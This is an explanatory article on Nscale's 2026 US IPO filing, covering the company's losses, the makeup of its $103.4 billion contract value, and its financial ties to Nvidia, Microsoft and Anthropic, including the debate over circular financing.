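# Nscale's ties to Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic in its 2026 IPO filing

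## Nscale and its September 2026 IPO filing

Nscale is a London company that builds data centres and rents out the chips inside them to businesses that develop or run artificial intelligence (AI). The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which are used to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia makes most of them. On 18 September 2026 Nscale filed papers in the United States for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It reported $140.6 million of revenue for the first half of the year and $103.4 billion of signed customer contracts, nearly all for computing capacity it has not yet switched on.

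Much of the filing concerns Nscale's dealings with Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Nvidia supplies Nscale's GPUs and is also an investor, a customer and a guarantor of some of Nscale's obligations. Microsoft, which runs the Azure cloud service, has agreed to rent capacity at many of Nscale's sites. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, signed in August 2026 for capacity at Monarch, a campus that Nscale plans to build in Mason County, West Virginia.

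### What a neocloud sells

Nscale is what the industry calls a "neocloud", a company that mainly rents out AI chips in data centres. General cloud providers such as Azure and Amazon also sell databases, storage, office software and other services. Nscale is usually compared with CoreWeave and Nebius. The Information's *How Nscale's Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* calls it a "puny, relatively new entrant" among neoclouds.

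A neocloud provides a large customer with thousands of GPUs, joined by a fast network so that they work almost like a single machine, along with the electricity, cooling, storage and software needed to keep them in use. Nscale (2025) lists most of these as part of its service, and says it delivers them from data centres it owns and from "colocated" ones, where it rents space in a building that other firms also use. The big contracts run for years on "take-or-pay" terms, under which the customer pays for the capacity it has reserved even if it doesn't use it. These terms give the customer a fixed price and the neocloud a predictable income that it can show to lenders.

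Nscale needs the lenders because it has to pay for land, a power supply, a building and chips before a customer owes anything for using them. A young neocloud can therefore have an enormous order book and very little revenue, and Nscale is an extreme case. At the end of August 2026 it had 25,000 GPUs running, five data centres in operation and another 12 under contract, according to 中新经纬's *AI云服务商Nscale递交美股上市申请，上半年净亏损10.2亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news service's summary of a CNBC report. The running GPUs were about one in eighteen of the 461,000 it had running or under contract.

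### From crypto mining to a $14.6 billion valuation

The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* traces Nscale back to Arkon Energy, a Melbourne cryptocurrency miner. A crypto miner finds cheap electricity and fills a building with processors that run day and night. An AI data centre needs the same power connections and much of the same know-how, although its chips cost far more and its customers expect far greater reliability. Forkast names the founders as Joshua Payne, now chief executive, and Nathan Townsend, and dates the company to May 2024. In mid-2024 Nscale bought Kontena, a maker of modular data centres. Suppliers can deliver these prefabricated units in months, while a conventional site takes 24 to 36 months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*.

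The date Nscale became a separate company is less clear than its founding date suggests. In March 2026, The Information's *Nscale Crashes the Big Leagues of Data Center Developers* said Nscale appeared to have been independent for about six months. According to Rijo's *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (2026), a reorganisation in May 2026 put both the main Nscale business and Arkon under a new English parent, Nscale Limited, so Arkon, the miner that gave rise to Nscale, is now a subsidiary in the Nscale group.

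In September 2025 Nscale raised $1.1 billion in a Series B, usually a start-up's second large sale of shares to private investors. The Norwegian industrial group Aker led the round, and Nvidia, Dell and Nokia took part. Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reported that Aker would put in $285 million of cash and land for a 9.3% stake. That values Nscale at roughly $3.1 billion, but the estimate is imprecise because part of the payment was land.

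A second fundraising followed within weeks, and the two raised more than $1.5 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Is Said to Eye $2 Billion Funding Round* (2026). The second appears to have been a $433 million SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity"), in which investors pay at once and receive shares later, at a price that depends on the next funding round. In February 2026, Nscale (2026) announced a $1.4 billion loan secured by its GPUs. It was a "delayed draw" loan, in which the lenders commit the full sum at the start and the borrower takes the money in instalments as needed.

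In March, Nscale raised $2 billion in a Series C led by Aker and the investment firm 8090 Industries, with Nvidia again taking part. Sheryl Sandberg, formerly of Meta, and Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister, joined the board along with Susan Decker. Nscale (2026) gave its valuation in the round as $14.6 billion, between four and five times what Aker's stake had implied less than six months earlier. Revenue can explain very little of the increase, as it was $33.0 million in the whole of 2025. Investors were paying for signed contracts, access to power and the expectation that Nscale would turn these into working data centres.

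### What an S-1 is for

By then preparations for a listing had begun. Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on Form S-1. Most of it consists of the prospectus, which investors read when deciding whether to buy. SEC staff review the drafts and send comments, the company answers with amendments, and it cannot sell the shares until the SEC declares the statement effective. The SEC does not judge whether the shares are worth buying. The Securities Act of 1933 instead requires the company to disclose what investors would reasonably want to know so that they can decide for themselves.

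Customers matter under that principle because a company that relies on one buyer can lose that revenue if the buyer leaves. US accounting rules require a company to report any customer that supplies 10% or more of its revenue, though not necessarily by name. SEC rules also require it to describe its dependence on particular customers where that dependence is material, and to file the contracts on which its business substantially depends.

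The company must separately describe transactions above $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive or a holder of more than 5% of a class of its voting shares has a material interest. The worry is that such insiders can get terms from the company that a stranger could not, or make its sales look better than they would be in an open market. Both concerns apply to an investor that is also a supplier and a customer.

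The prospectus must also contain risk factors, which describe what could harm the business. They inform investors and help protect the company from lawsuits. Section 11 of the 1933 Act lets buyers sue if a registration statement contained a materially false statement or left out a material fact it needed to include. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, and its directors and banks are liable too unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. A buyer who loses money because of a risk the prospectus clearly described will struggle to argue that the company hid it. American courts also treat a forecast as less likely to mislead when it comes with specific warnings. Congress wrote a version of that protection into law in 1995 but excluded IPOs, which gives lawyers working on a first listing more reason to warn thoroughly.

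A risk factor on its own is weak evidence that something will go wrong, because lawyers list remote dangers alongside pressing ones in much the same tone. "We will require additional capital to fund our business", a line that Dina quotes in *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (2026), would be true of almost any company that builds data centres. Statements of fact within the warnings are stronger evidence. According to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026), Nscale disclosed that it had no binding commitments for the financing it needs to fulfil the Anthropic contracts. Nscale would be answerable for that statement if it were false on the day of filing.

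### The offering

Nscale publicly filed for its IPO on 18 September 2026, about seven months after its first confidential draft. Reuters' *Nvidia-backed UK AI firm Nscale hires banks for IPO, sources say* (2026) reported on 3 February that Nscale had hired Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. Two weeks later Nscale sent the SEC the first draft confidentially, as US rules allow, and it sent amended drafts in May, June and August. The public filing has the SEC accession number 0001193125-26-395475, and Nscale filed an amendment on 12 November. The figures from both public documents in this and later sections come from press accounts.

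Nscale has applied to list its ordinary shares on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker NSCL. Morgan Stanley joined the other two banks in leading the offering, and about twenty more institutions have smaller roles. The September prospectus left blank the number of shares, the price range and the expected proceeds. This is normal at that stage, since banks prefer to set a range shortly before they begin taking orders, but the blanks were still there in November. The available information about the offering's size comes from unnamed sources and a leaked memo. Deutscher's *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Nscale wanted to raise up to $3 billion. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets co-ordinates for IPO in New York* mentions reports of a $35 billion valuation, but by late October Payne was telling staff that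 the target was $30 billion and the listing was on schedule. Later reports said the listing had been delayed to 2027.

Nscale says the money will fund its data centres, technology and running costs, without giving specifics. It qualifies as an "emerging growth company", a category Congress created to make listing easier for younger firms, so it may present two years of audited accounts instead of three. A third year would add little, since the business began only in 2024.

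### The first-half accounts

According to its accounts for the six months to 30 June 2026, Nscale had begun to earn significant revenue but was spending much more than it earned.

| US$ million | First half 2026 | First half 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 140.6 | 10.4 |
| Cost of revenue, before depreciation and amortisation | 189.6 | 7.8 |
| Product and technology spending | 51.3 | 7.9 |
| Net loss | 1,020.1 | 368.9 |

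Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than thirteen times what it had been a year earlier. The Next Web reports about $37 million for the first quarter, which leaves a little over $100 million for the second. Nscale attributes much of the growth to GPUs at sites in Portugal and Norway that started operating during the half-year. But the direct cost of providing the service rose faster than revenue. Revenue had exceeded that cost by $2.6 million in the first half of 2025, but fell $49 million short of it in the first half of 2026. These figures exclude depreciation of the chips, normally one of a neocloud's largest expenses. Timing probably explains part of the shortfall, since Nscale has to pay for a new site's staff, space and power before the site has a full load of paying customers.

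Less than half of the $1.02 billion net loss came from running the business. The operating loss, the amount by which the costs of the business exceeded its revenue, was $492 million. Fair-value losses added another $457 million. The remaining $71 million or so would be interest, tax and other items.

A company records a fair-value loss when an asset on its books falls in value or a liability rises in value, and the loss need not involve any payment. Suppose a start-up raises $100 million by issuing notes that holders can exchange for a fixed number of shares. If the shares double in value, the right to receive them is worth about $200 million. Where accounting rules require the company to carry the notes at their current value, it must record the $100 million increase in its liabilities as a loss. A rising valuation can therefore increase a company's reported losses. Existing shareholders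 still bear a real cost, because they will own a smaller part of the company once the notes turn into shares. Nscale raised money through instruments of this general kind while its valuation was climbing steeply, so large fair-value losses would be expected.

These losses also distort the comparison with 2025. EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) compares the November amendment's estimates for the nine months to 30 September with the same months of 2025. The net loss rose roughly fourfold, from $433.3 million to $1.69 billion. The operating loss rose twelvefold, from $67.6 million to $837.5 million, almost as fast as revenue, which rose from $21.3 million to $307.5 million. The net loss alone therefore makes revenue appear to have grown much faster than losses, when in the business itself it grew only slightly faster.

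Nscale's operating loss fell relative to its revenue during 2026, from $3.50 per dollar of revenue in the first half to around $2.10 in the third quarter. The third-quarter ratio comes from subtracting the first-half figures from Nscale's nine-month estimates, which leaves about $167 million of revenue and $345 million of operating loss. Nscale had not finished closing its books for the quarter when it gave these estimates, and its auditor, KPMG, had neither audited nor reviewed them.

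Nscale's first-half accounts include little of its debt. Dina, drawing partly on Bloomberg, puts the company's total debt at $137.4 million at the end of June and $5.5 billion at the end of September. 中新经纬 gives a higher figure, more than $8 billion at the end of August, most likely because it includes loans that lenders had committed but Nscale had not yet drawn. By either figure, Nscale borrowed almost all of the money after the first half, so the interest will appear only in later accounts.

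## What the $103.4 billion of contracts counts

The $103.4 billion is the total that Nscale's customers could pay over the full life of the contracts they had signed by 31 August 2026. Nscale calls this "active and contracted total contract value". Nscale includes a contract as soon as the customer signs it, even if construction of the data centre hasn't started. The contract produces revenue only once the customer is receiving the service, and by the end of August customers were receiving service under contracts worth about $2.6 billion.

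### From signature to revenue

A signed contract can take a long time to produce revenue. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Nscale on a partnership with the humanoid robot maker Figure, announced the deal on 4 September. Figure made an initial commitment of $3.5 billion and intends to go beyond $6 billion. Nscale aims to install the first GPUs at Barstow, Texas, in the second half of 2027, so until then the deal can add billions to contract value but nothing to GPU rental revenue. The spending above $3.5 billion doesn't belong in contract value until Figure signs for it.

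Suppose a customer agrees to pay Nscale $10 million a month for five years. Contract value rises by $600 million on the day of signing, but revenue does not change. If the customer pays a deposit, Nscale records it as a liability rather than revenue, because it owes the customer either a service or a refund.

Nscale then has to finance the equipment, usually by borrowing. It has arranged about $3 billion of delayed-draw loans for two American sites, with up to $1.85 billion for Ward County, Texas, which includes Barstow, and up to $1.2 billion for Madison, North Carolina. Nscale draws such loans as it deploys the hardware, according to City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*, so the debt grows in its accounts along with the equipment.

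A loan for a site does not necessarily cover the full cost of equipping it. The Madison loan comes to $30 million per megawatt of the site's capacity and the Ward County loan to less than $7 million, though both pay for GPUs, networking and cooling. Differences in prices and site conditions are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so Nscale probably needs substantial funding from other sources for Ward County.

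Construction and chip delivery come next, and either can run late. In mid-October Nscale was six months behind schedule at Glomfjord, a Norwegian data centre it is developing for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. EconoTimes' *Nscale's Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) attributes the delay to leaks in the cooling system, local regulations and slow construction.

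In the invented contract, a six-month delay would hold back $60 million of revenue. Nscale would lose that money if the contract ends on a fixed date, but would still collect the full $600 million if the five years start when the service does. Its contracts set delivery milestones and penalise delays, so it may also owe the customer a penalty, and it must keep paying interest on its debt.

Once the GPUs are installed, the customer checks that they work as agreed and accepts them. EconoTimes reports that under one of the Anthropic agreements, the service term for each block of capacity begins only at this point. Nscale can then start billing, usually monthly, and records revenue as it provides the service.

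### Remaining performance obligations

The accounting measure of future revenue, called remaining performance obligations, is the price of the services a company has promised under its contracts but not yet provided. US rules generally require a listed company to report the total in the notes to its accounts and to say when it expects to recognise it as revenue. The hypothetical contract would add $600 million to this measure at signing, and $480 million would remain after a year of service.

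Contract value has no standard definition, and companies can decide for themselves what to put in it. The rules for remaining performance obligations are stricter in several ways:

- A company leaves out extra capacity that the customer may order but hasn't yet ordered.
- It leaves out later years if the customer can cancel them without a substantial penalty.
- It includes an uncertain amount, such as a price that falls if delivery is late, only to the extent that it is unlikely to have to reverse the revenue later.
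- If a contract gives the customer control of particular machines, the company may have to treat it as a lease and report the future payments separately.

These differences could matter a great deal for Nscale because the amounts in its two largest deals, which make up roughly 85% of contract value, are maximums. Microsoft may pay up to about $43.8 billion and Anthropic up to about $44.6 billion.

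Remaining performance obligations, the stricter measure, would still include some unbuilt data centres, because a company counts a firm promise to provide computing capacity whether or not it has built the site or raised the money. The measure is therefore a better guide to how much customers have firmly committed to pay, but it is little help in judging whether Nscale can deliver.

Press coverage of the filing has focused on contract value, but the dates give a rough upper limit for remaining performance obligations. Nscale's first-half accounts run to 30 June and Anthropic signed on 25 August, so the obligations in those accounts cannot include Anthropic's contracts. Without Anthropic's $44.6 billion, contract value at the end of August would have been $58.8 billion. Unless Nscale lost a large contract in July or August, its remaining performance obligations at the end of June can hardly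 have been higher than that. Much of any gap between the two measures in the September filing would therefore come from the difference in dates rather than from stricter accounting.

### From $38 billion to $103.4 billion

Nscale's contract value nearly tripled in the first eight months of 2026, and most of the increase came in August.

| Date | Contract value | Part already active | GPUs running or contracted |
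|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $38 billion | $0.5 billion | not reported |
| Early August 2026 | about $51 billion | not reported | nearly 289,000 |
| 31 August 2026 | $103.4 billion | $2.6 billion | 461,000 |

The total grew by about $13 billion in the seven months to early August, then by about $52 billion in less than four weeks. Anthropic's contracts account for about 85% of that $52 billion. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*, which draws on investor documents that The Information reviewed, also mentions contracts with other AI developers. The total may also include Figure's $3.5 billion deal, because it became public only four days after the cut-off.

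That remainder of nearly $8 billion is uncertain because the $51 billion figure did not come from the filing. SiliconANGLE attributes it to Bloomberg's unnamed sources and describes it as the value of Nscale's data-centre contracts with customers. That sounds like the same measure, but Nscale may have calculated it on a slightly different basis or at an earlier date.

Nscale appears to have left most or all of at least one very large announced deal out of the total. SiliconANGLE reports that Microsoft commissioned 1.35 gigawatts of capacity at Monarch in March 2026. Nscale's September filing lists 1.37 gigawatts of active and contracted capacity across all customers and sites. If that figure included the Monarch order, it would leave almost nothing for Anthropic, ByteDance or Microsoft's own contracts elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft had not yet signed a binding contract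 for the Monarch capacity.

The filing also lists 10 gigawatts of power that Nscale could develop, counting sites it owns or controls and its power purchase agreements. Nscale might be able to sell this capacity in future, but signed contracts cover about a seventh as much.

### Running and contracted GPUs

About 25,000 GPUs were running at the end of August, or 5.4% of the total. The Next Web had reported about the same number in early August, so the number in service barely changed during the month, while Nscale's commitments grew by about 172,000 GPUs.

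The active share is even smaller by value, at 2.5%. The active contracts are worth about $104,000 per running GPU over their full terms, and the rest about $231,000 per GPU still to come. Newer hardware probably explains part of the difference. By early August, Nscale had contracted for 194,000 of Nvidia's latest-generation Vera Rubin GPUs, which should rent for more than older chips. Longer contracts would also raise the value per GPU.

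The other $100.8 billion depends on capacity that is not yet in service. The sites are at different stages, though they are often called "unbuilt", as in The Information's argument that Nscale's unbuilt data centres undercut its pitch to investors. At Madison, Nscale is refitting a colocation site. Glomfjord is late but under construction. At Monarch, where Nscale plans to put all of Anthropic's capacity, it has to build a campus with its own power supply. Contracts at Madison are therefore probably closer to producing revenue than those at Monarch, though the total counts each dollar of contract value equally.

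The active part of Nscale's contracts grew fivefold between December and August, and its share of the total roughly doubled, from 1.3% to 2.5%. But Nscale signed new business much faster than it switched on GPUs. The part not yet in service grew by $63 billion over the same period, or about $30 for every dollar of growth in the active part.

### What the contracts would bring in each year

The contracts have an average term of 5.7 years, according to The Energy Mag. Spread evenly over that term, $103.4 billion would be about $18.1 billion a year. That is about 64 times Nscale's annualized revenue of $281 million, which is double its revenue of $140.6 million in the first half of 2026.

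This comparison goes out of date quickly because Nscale was still filling new sites in the first half. Based on Nscale's November estimates, third-quarter revenue was about $167 million, or $668 million a year at that rate, which lowers the multiple to 27. Most of that multiple comes from the number of chips, since Nscale's running and contracted GPUs total 18 times the number running. The rest comes from revenue per GPU, which would have to rise from about $27,000 a year to $39,000, assuming roughly 25,000 GPUs were in service throughout the quarter.

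The $18.1 billion is a rough indication of scale, and The Energy Mag describes the figures in the investor documents as illustrative rather than as revenue guidance. To earn that much in a single year, Nscale would need nearly all of its contracts running at once and its customers paying the maximum. But the contracts will start at different times as Nscale finishes each site, and some may end before others reach full capacity. Figure's first GPUs are due no earlier than mid-2027, and Microsoft's payments could run until December 2033.

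Dividing the total by an average contract length can also mislead. If one contract were worth $90 billion over nine years and another $10 billion over two, the customers would pay $15 billion a year for the first two years and $10 billion a year after that. The simple average of the two terms is 5.5 years, and dividing $100 billion by 5.5 gives $18.2 billion, more than the customers would pay in any year. Weighting the average by contract value gives 8.3 years and an annual figure of $12 billion, which is too low for the first two years and too high for the rest. An estimate based on the 5.7-year average could be too high or too low, depending on how Nscale calculated the average and how much the contracts differ in length.

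Nscale tells investors that its fixed-price, take-or-pay contracts make its income predictable for years. This is an advantage over renting out GPUs by the hour, where the price can fall as soon as a better chip arrives or a competitor opens a new site. Under a five-year contract, the customer bears most of that risk. But this protection covers only capacity that the customer has accepted. Until then, the greater risk is that Nscale fails to deliver on time.

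Margins should also improve as sites fill up, because each additional paying customer brings in more revenue than direct cost. The figures in Rijo offer some early support for this. Nscale's direct costs rose from $0.75 per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 to about $1.67 in the second half, as new sites added their costs. They then fell to $1.35 in the first half of 2026, reversing about a third of the increase.

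These ratios leave out depreciation, which will rise as Nscale puts more GPUs into service, and interest on the money it borrows to buy them. Fixed prices also limit how far margins can recover. If electricity, repairs or borrowing cost more than Nscale expected when it signed, it has to cover the difference for the rest of the contract unless the terms let it pass the cost on to the customer.

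## Nvidia as supplier, investor, customer and guarantor

Chips are normally the largest cost of an AI data centre, so much of the money Nvidia puts into Nscale as an investor or customer can return to Nvidia as payment for chips. Critics of the AI boom argue that such deals make demand for chips look stronger than it is.

### Supplying the chips

In its large contracts, Nscale promises particular Nvidia products. In October 2025 it said it had contracted to deploy about 200,000 GB300 GPUs, most or all of them for Microsoft, according to The Energy Mag. The GB300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation, and Vera Rubin is the next generation. By early August 2026, Vera Rubin made up 194,000 of the nearly 289,000 GPUs Nscale had running or under contract. If GPUs were counted the same way in October and August, at most 95,000 of the total are GB300s, so Microsoft has probably switched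 part of its order to newer chips or reduced the order. The Ward County loan in Texas pays for both types, according to Nscale's financing announcement. Anthropic's capacity at Monarch will use Vera Rubin.

Nscale may not buy these chips from Nvidia directly. In its report for the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) lists AI clouds among its "indirect customers", which buy through companies such as server makers and system integrators. Dell is a plausible intermediary because it builds servers around Nvidia's chips and has invested in Nscale alongside Nvidia, but the investment doesn't prove that Dell supplies Nscale's servers.

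*AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%* (杨, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists Nscale's heavy dependence on Nvidia for GPUs as a risk. The November amendment adds that Nvidia has no duty to "give us priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products", in a passage that Dina takes from Bloomberg. Allocation matters most when orders exceed supply. If its chips arrive late, Nscale could have a finished building with nothing to rent out, and it could face contractual penalties for delay unless its contracts excuse delays caused by a supplier.

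Nscale could not easily turn to another chip maker. Its customers have ordered Nvidia systems, its lenders have agreed to finance them, and engineers design a site's cooling and networking around the hardware it will hold. Nscale also has little bargaining power with Nvidia. At the end of August, it still had about 436,000 GPUs to switch on. At an assumed $40,000 each, they would cost about $17 billion over several years, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the July quarter alone.

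### Shares, warrants and convertible notes

Nvidia took part in Nscale's Series B in September 2025, in the $433 million SAFE that Nscale (2025) announced days later, and in the Series C in March 2026. How much it contributed is mostly unknown, but Invezz reported in 2025 that it had recently invested £500 million, or about $670 million. If all of that went into the $1.1 billion Series B, Nvidia supplied about 60% of the round. The $2 billion that Nscale announced in March includes the earlier SAFE, so the three rounds raised about $3.1 billion in total.

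During the Series B, Nscale also gave Nvidia warrants, or rights to buy shares later at an agreed price. According to 杨, these made Nvidia a holder of more than 5% of the company. The prospectus doesn't give Nvidia's exact percentage, as 证券时报's *英伟达投的AI算力公司，冲刺美股IPO* (2026) notes, but it says Aker, the largest outside shareholder, holds about 23.9%.

Rijo reports that after the listing, Nvidia will be the only holder of a special class of non-voting shares in Nscale, while every ordinary share will have one vote. Nvidia will therefore be unable to vote on Nscale's directors or on a takeover. Press accounts of the filing mention no Nvidia board seat or special right to information. Nvidia's influence over Nscale comes mainly from its chips and its money, and doesn't depend on a vote.

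The largest investment came just before the public filing. On 15 September 2026 Nscale agreed to issue $3.1 billion of unsecured convertible notes, with $2.1 billion going to a group of investors and $1 billion to Nvidia, which could receive non-voting shares instead. Nvidia's part was due to close on 16 November. 证券时报 mistakenly attributes the entire $3.1 billion to Nvidia.

The November amendment put Nvidia's commitment at $2 billion instead of $1 billion, out of a total that was still a little over $3 billion. The $2 billion matches The Next Web's earlier *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026), which described talks over about $2 billion from Nvidia and $1.5 billion of notes led by the investment firm Third Point. Nvidia may have taken up notes meant for others, or the September filing may have counted half of Nvidia's money within the $2.1 billion.

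In September the Financial Times put Nvidia's total investment in Nscale at more than $2 billion, including $1 billion of convertible notes, according to ServerNews' *Британский необлачный провайдер Nscale подал заявку на IPO в США* (2026). If the rest came from earlier rounds, doubling the notes brings the total to more than $3 billion.

Few of the conversion terms have been published. Forkast reported that the notes led by Third Point would carry a "double-digit discount". In a financing shortly before an IPO, that usually means the holder can convert at a price at least 10% below what new shareholders pay. At a 10% discount, $2 billion of notes would convert into shares worth about $2.2 billion at the IPO price. If Nscale listed at the $30 billion valuation that Payne mentioned to staff in October, those shares would be about 7% of the company. With its existing stake, Nvidia would probably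 own more than 10%, even after new shares diluted that stake. Nvidia may have negotiated different terms, and a lower valuation would give it a larger share.

The notes are unsecured debt until they convert. If Nscale failed before then, Nvidia would rank behind the lenders that have a claim on Nscale's GPUs but ahead of shareholders. A delay to the listing could leave Nvidia in that position for longer.

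### Renting capacity back

Nvidia has also agreed to rent $1.2 billion of capacity from Nscale, just over 1% of Nscale's contract value, according to ServerNews, citing the Financial Times. Nvidia can use rented GPUs for its own research, but its agreements with neoclouds also have another purpose.

Nvidia describes its usual arrangement with neoclouds in its quarterly report, without singling out Nscale. The neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to rent computing services from it. If another customer offers a better price, the neocloud can stop serving Nvidia and sell the capacity to that customer, which reduces what Nvidia owes. In some cases Nvidia also receives a share of the revenue from that customer.

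Suppose Nvidia commits to pay $100 million a year for a group of GPUs. If a start-up offers $120 million, the neocloud can accept and may owe Nvidia part of the proceeds. If nobody else wants the GPUs, Nvidia pays the $100 million. The agreement works much like insurance against unrented GPUs, so a lender can count on at least $100 million a year in income when deciding how much to lend.

If Nscale's agreement follows this pattern, the $1.2 billion is weak evidence of demand for its services, because Nvidia would be paying most when other customers were scarce. The agreement would still be a large part of Nscale's business in the short run if it started before the big Microsoft and Anthropic sites, since contracts already in service came to only $2.6 billion at the end of August.

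### Guaranteeing the rent in Texas

A landlord that builds or converts a data centre usually borrows against the expected rent, so its lenders want a tenant that will still be paying in ten years. Nscale only started in 2024 and makes large losses, which gives lenders little reason to rely on its promise alone. A guarantee from Nvidia, which earned $59.7 billion in net income in the July quarter, lets them rely on Nvidia as well. Nscale can then lease a site it might otherwise be refused, or get it with a smaller deposit or a lower rent.

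Nvidia has guaranteed $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations at a site in Texas, ServerNews reports. The site is probably Cedarvale in Barstow, where Nscale rents 234 megawatts of capacity from Ionic Digital, a bitcoin-mining and data-centre company. Davis Polk's *Ionic Digital $2 billion lease agreement for hyperscale data center with Nscale* describes a ten-year "triple net" lease, in which the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

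The lease is worth about $2 billion to Ionic, or $200 million a year on average, so Nvidia's guarantee of up to $860 million would cover a little over four years of rent. If Nscale stopped paying after seven years, about $600 million would remain, and Nvidia could have to pay all of it. If Nscale stopped after two years, $1.6 billion would remain, and Ionic would have to find another tenant or bear the loss beyond Nvidia's $860 million. A guarantor can normally try to recover what it has paid from the company that defaulted, but Nvidia might recover little if Nscale were insolvent. These figures hold only if the cap stays the same throughout the lease, and many guarantees shrink as the tenant pays.

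The amount is small for Nvidia, a little more than it earned in an average day of the July quarter. In its quarterly report, Nvidia lists a maximum exposure of $3.5 billion on lease guarantees for neoclouds. The Texas guarantee would make up about a quarter of that, assuming Nvidia had signed it by then.

Nvidia was discussing a much larger guarantee in October. The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* reported that it was in talks to provide billions of dollars of support for the debt that would pay for Anthropic's 460-megawatt building at Monarch. In *英伟达出手背书新兴云厂商*, a Chinese summary of that report, 龙 estimates the amount at about $5.5 billion, based on an industry estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt for a data centre without its computing equipment. That would be more than six times the Texas guarantee.

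Nvidia would support Monarch with a residual value guarantee, which protects lenders if the building loses value. If Nscale missed its construction payments, Nvidia would pay in its place, then hold the site temporarily while helping to arrange a sale and a new lease, according to 龙. The guarantee would let Nscale borrow at an investment-grade rating. Nvidia would carry more risk than in Texas because it could end up responsible for an unfinished building. Dina (2026), in *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’*, noted at the end of October that the companies had not signed the deal and could still change its terms.

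### The path of a dollar

Suppose Nvidia pays Nscale $1 for new shares, Nscale spends it on servers and, for simplicity, the whole dollar returns to Nvidia. Nvidia's direct cost in the July quarter was about 25 cents per dollar of sales, so it gets $1 of Nscale shares for a net direct cost of about 25 cents. Research, overheads and tax reduce the benefit, but Nvidia still pays far less for the shares than their price, provided that Nscale would not have bought the chips without the investment.

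Nvidia also accounts for the sale and the investment differently. The sale adds to revenue and profit immediately. The investment is an asset, so it reduces profit only if the shares lose value, and Nvidia can record a gain if they rise. Nvidia's gains on shares in other companies came to $23.7 billion in the six months to July, about a sixth of its pre-tax profit.

Microsoft or another customer then rents the chips from Nscale, which uses the rent to run the site and repay its lenders. When Nvidia is the customer, it pays Nscale rent on top of its investment and records the rent as an expense. Borrowing lets Nscale buy more from Nvidia than it could with shareholders' money alone. If lenders provide $3 for each $1 from shareholders, Nvidia's $1 helps pay for $4 of buildings and equipment, and much of that spending goes to Nvidia.

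### The charge of circular financing

Critics say this loop inflates demand. A supplier that funds its customers can report sales that would not have happened otherwise, and other companies may then build factories and power stations to meet demand that depends on the supplier's own money. In the late 1990s, telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to young network companies, which used it to buy the makers' equipment. When many of those companies failed, the makers lost both the loans and the orders.

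Nvidia's accounts show that it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. That equals 24% of its revenue for the period, though some of those companies may buy few or no Nvidia chips. 龙, again citing The Information, puts Nvidia's credit support for, and investment in, neoclouds and other large customers at about $170 billion.

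Nvidia says its agreements with neoclouds give start-ups, researchers and governments wider access to its systems. It has also said that it wants other investors to pay for more of its customers' purchases. In August 2026, according to INDmoney, it announced a plan with six investment firms to raise money from insurers, private-credit funds and other institutions. These investors would finance the equipment and be repaid from customers' rent. This would answer part of the criticism, because investors with their own money at risk would have to judge whether the demand was real.

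A lease would do less to answer the concern if Nvidia also guaranteed the rent. In the same month, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for data centres in Ohio that OpenAI will use. Lenders to such a project can rely on Nvidia's finances and worry less about whether the tenant will earn enough to pay.

Defenders of these deals also argue that Nvidia's investments are small compared with what the final customers have agreed to spend. For Nscale, whether they are small depends on which figures are compared.

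| Nvidia's money | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion of rent | $103.4 billion of contract value | 1% |
| $2 billion to $3 billion invested | $103.4 billion of contract value | 2% to 3% |
| $2 billion to $3 billion invested | $17 billion for GPUs not yet running, at the assumed price | 12% to 17% |
| $2 billion to $3 billion invested | $6.8 billion of shares and convertible notes | 29% to 44% |

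The first two comparisons favour Nvidia. Its own rent is a tiny part of Nscale's contracts, and even $3 billion would cover only a small fraction of what customers have committed to spend. Microsoft is highly profitable and does not need Nvidia's money to pay its bills. Anthropic is a less clear case, because Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. Some of what Anthropic pays Nscale could therefore also have come from Nvidia, but Anthropic has many other investors and a large income from customers.

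Comparing Nvidia's money with contract value understates its importance, however, because most of the contract value is years away, while Nvidia's money comes at the start, when Nscale needs it most. The last comparison combines the $3.7 billion of share capital that ServerNews attributes to the data firm Dealroom with the $3.1 billion of convertible notes. Nvidia has supplied or promised between 30% and just over 40% of this total. This money absorbs losses before secured lenders do, which makes them more willing to lend.

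The case that Nvidia is helping Nscale, a fragile company, order far more chips than it otherwise could is much stronger than the case that Nvidia is inventing the final demand, which is weak. The orders may still prove sound if Microsoft and Anthropic use the capacity. If the two companies don't, Nvidia could lose chip sales, see its investment fall in value and have to pay under its guarantees at about the same time.

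### Conflicting interests and rival neoclouds

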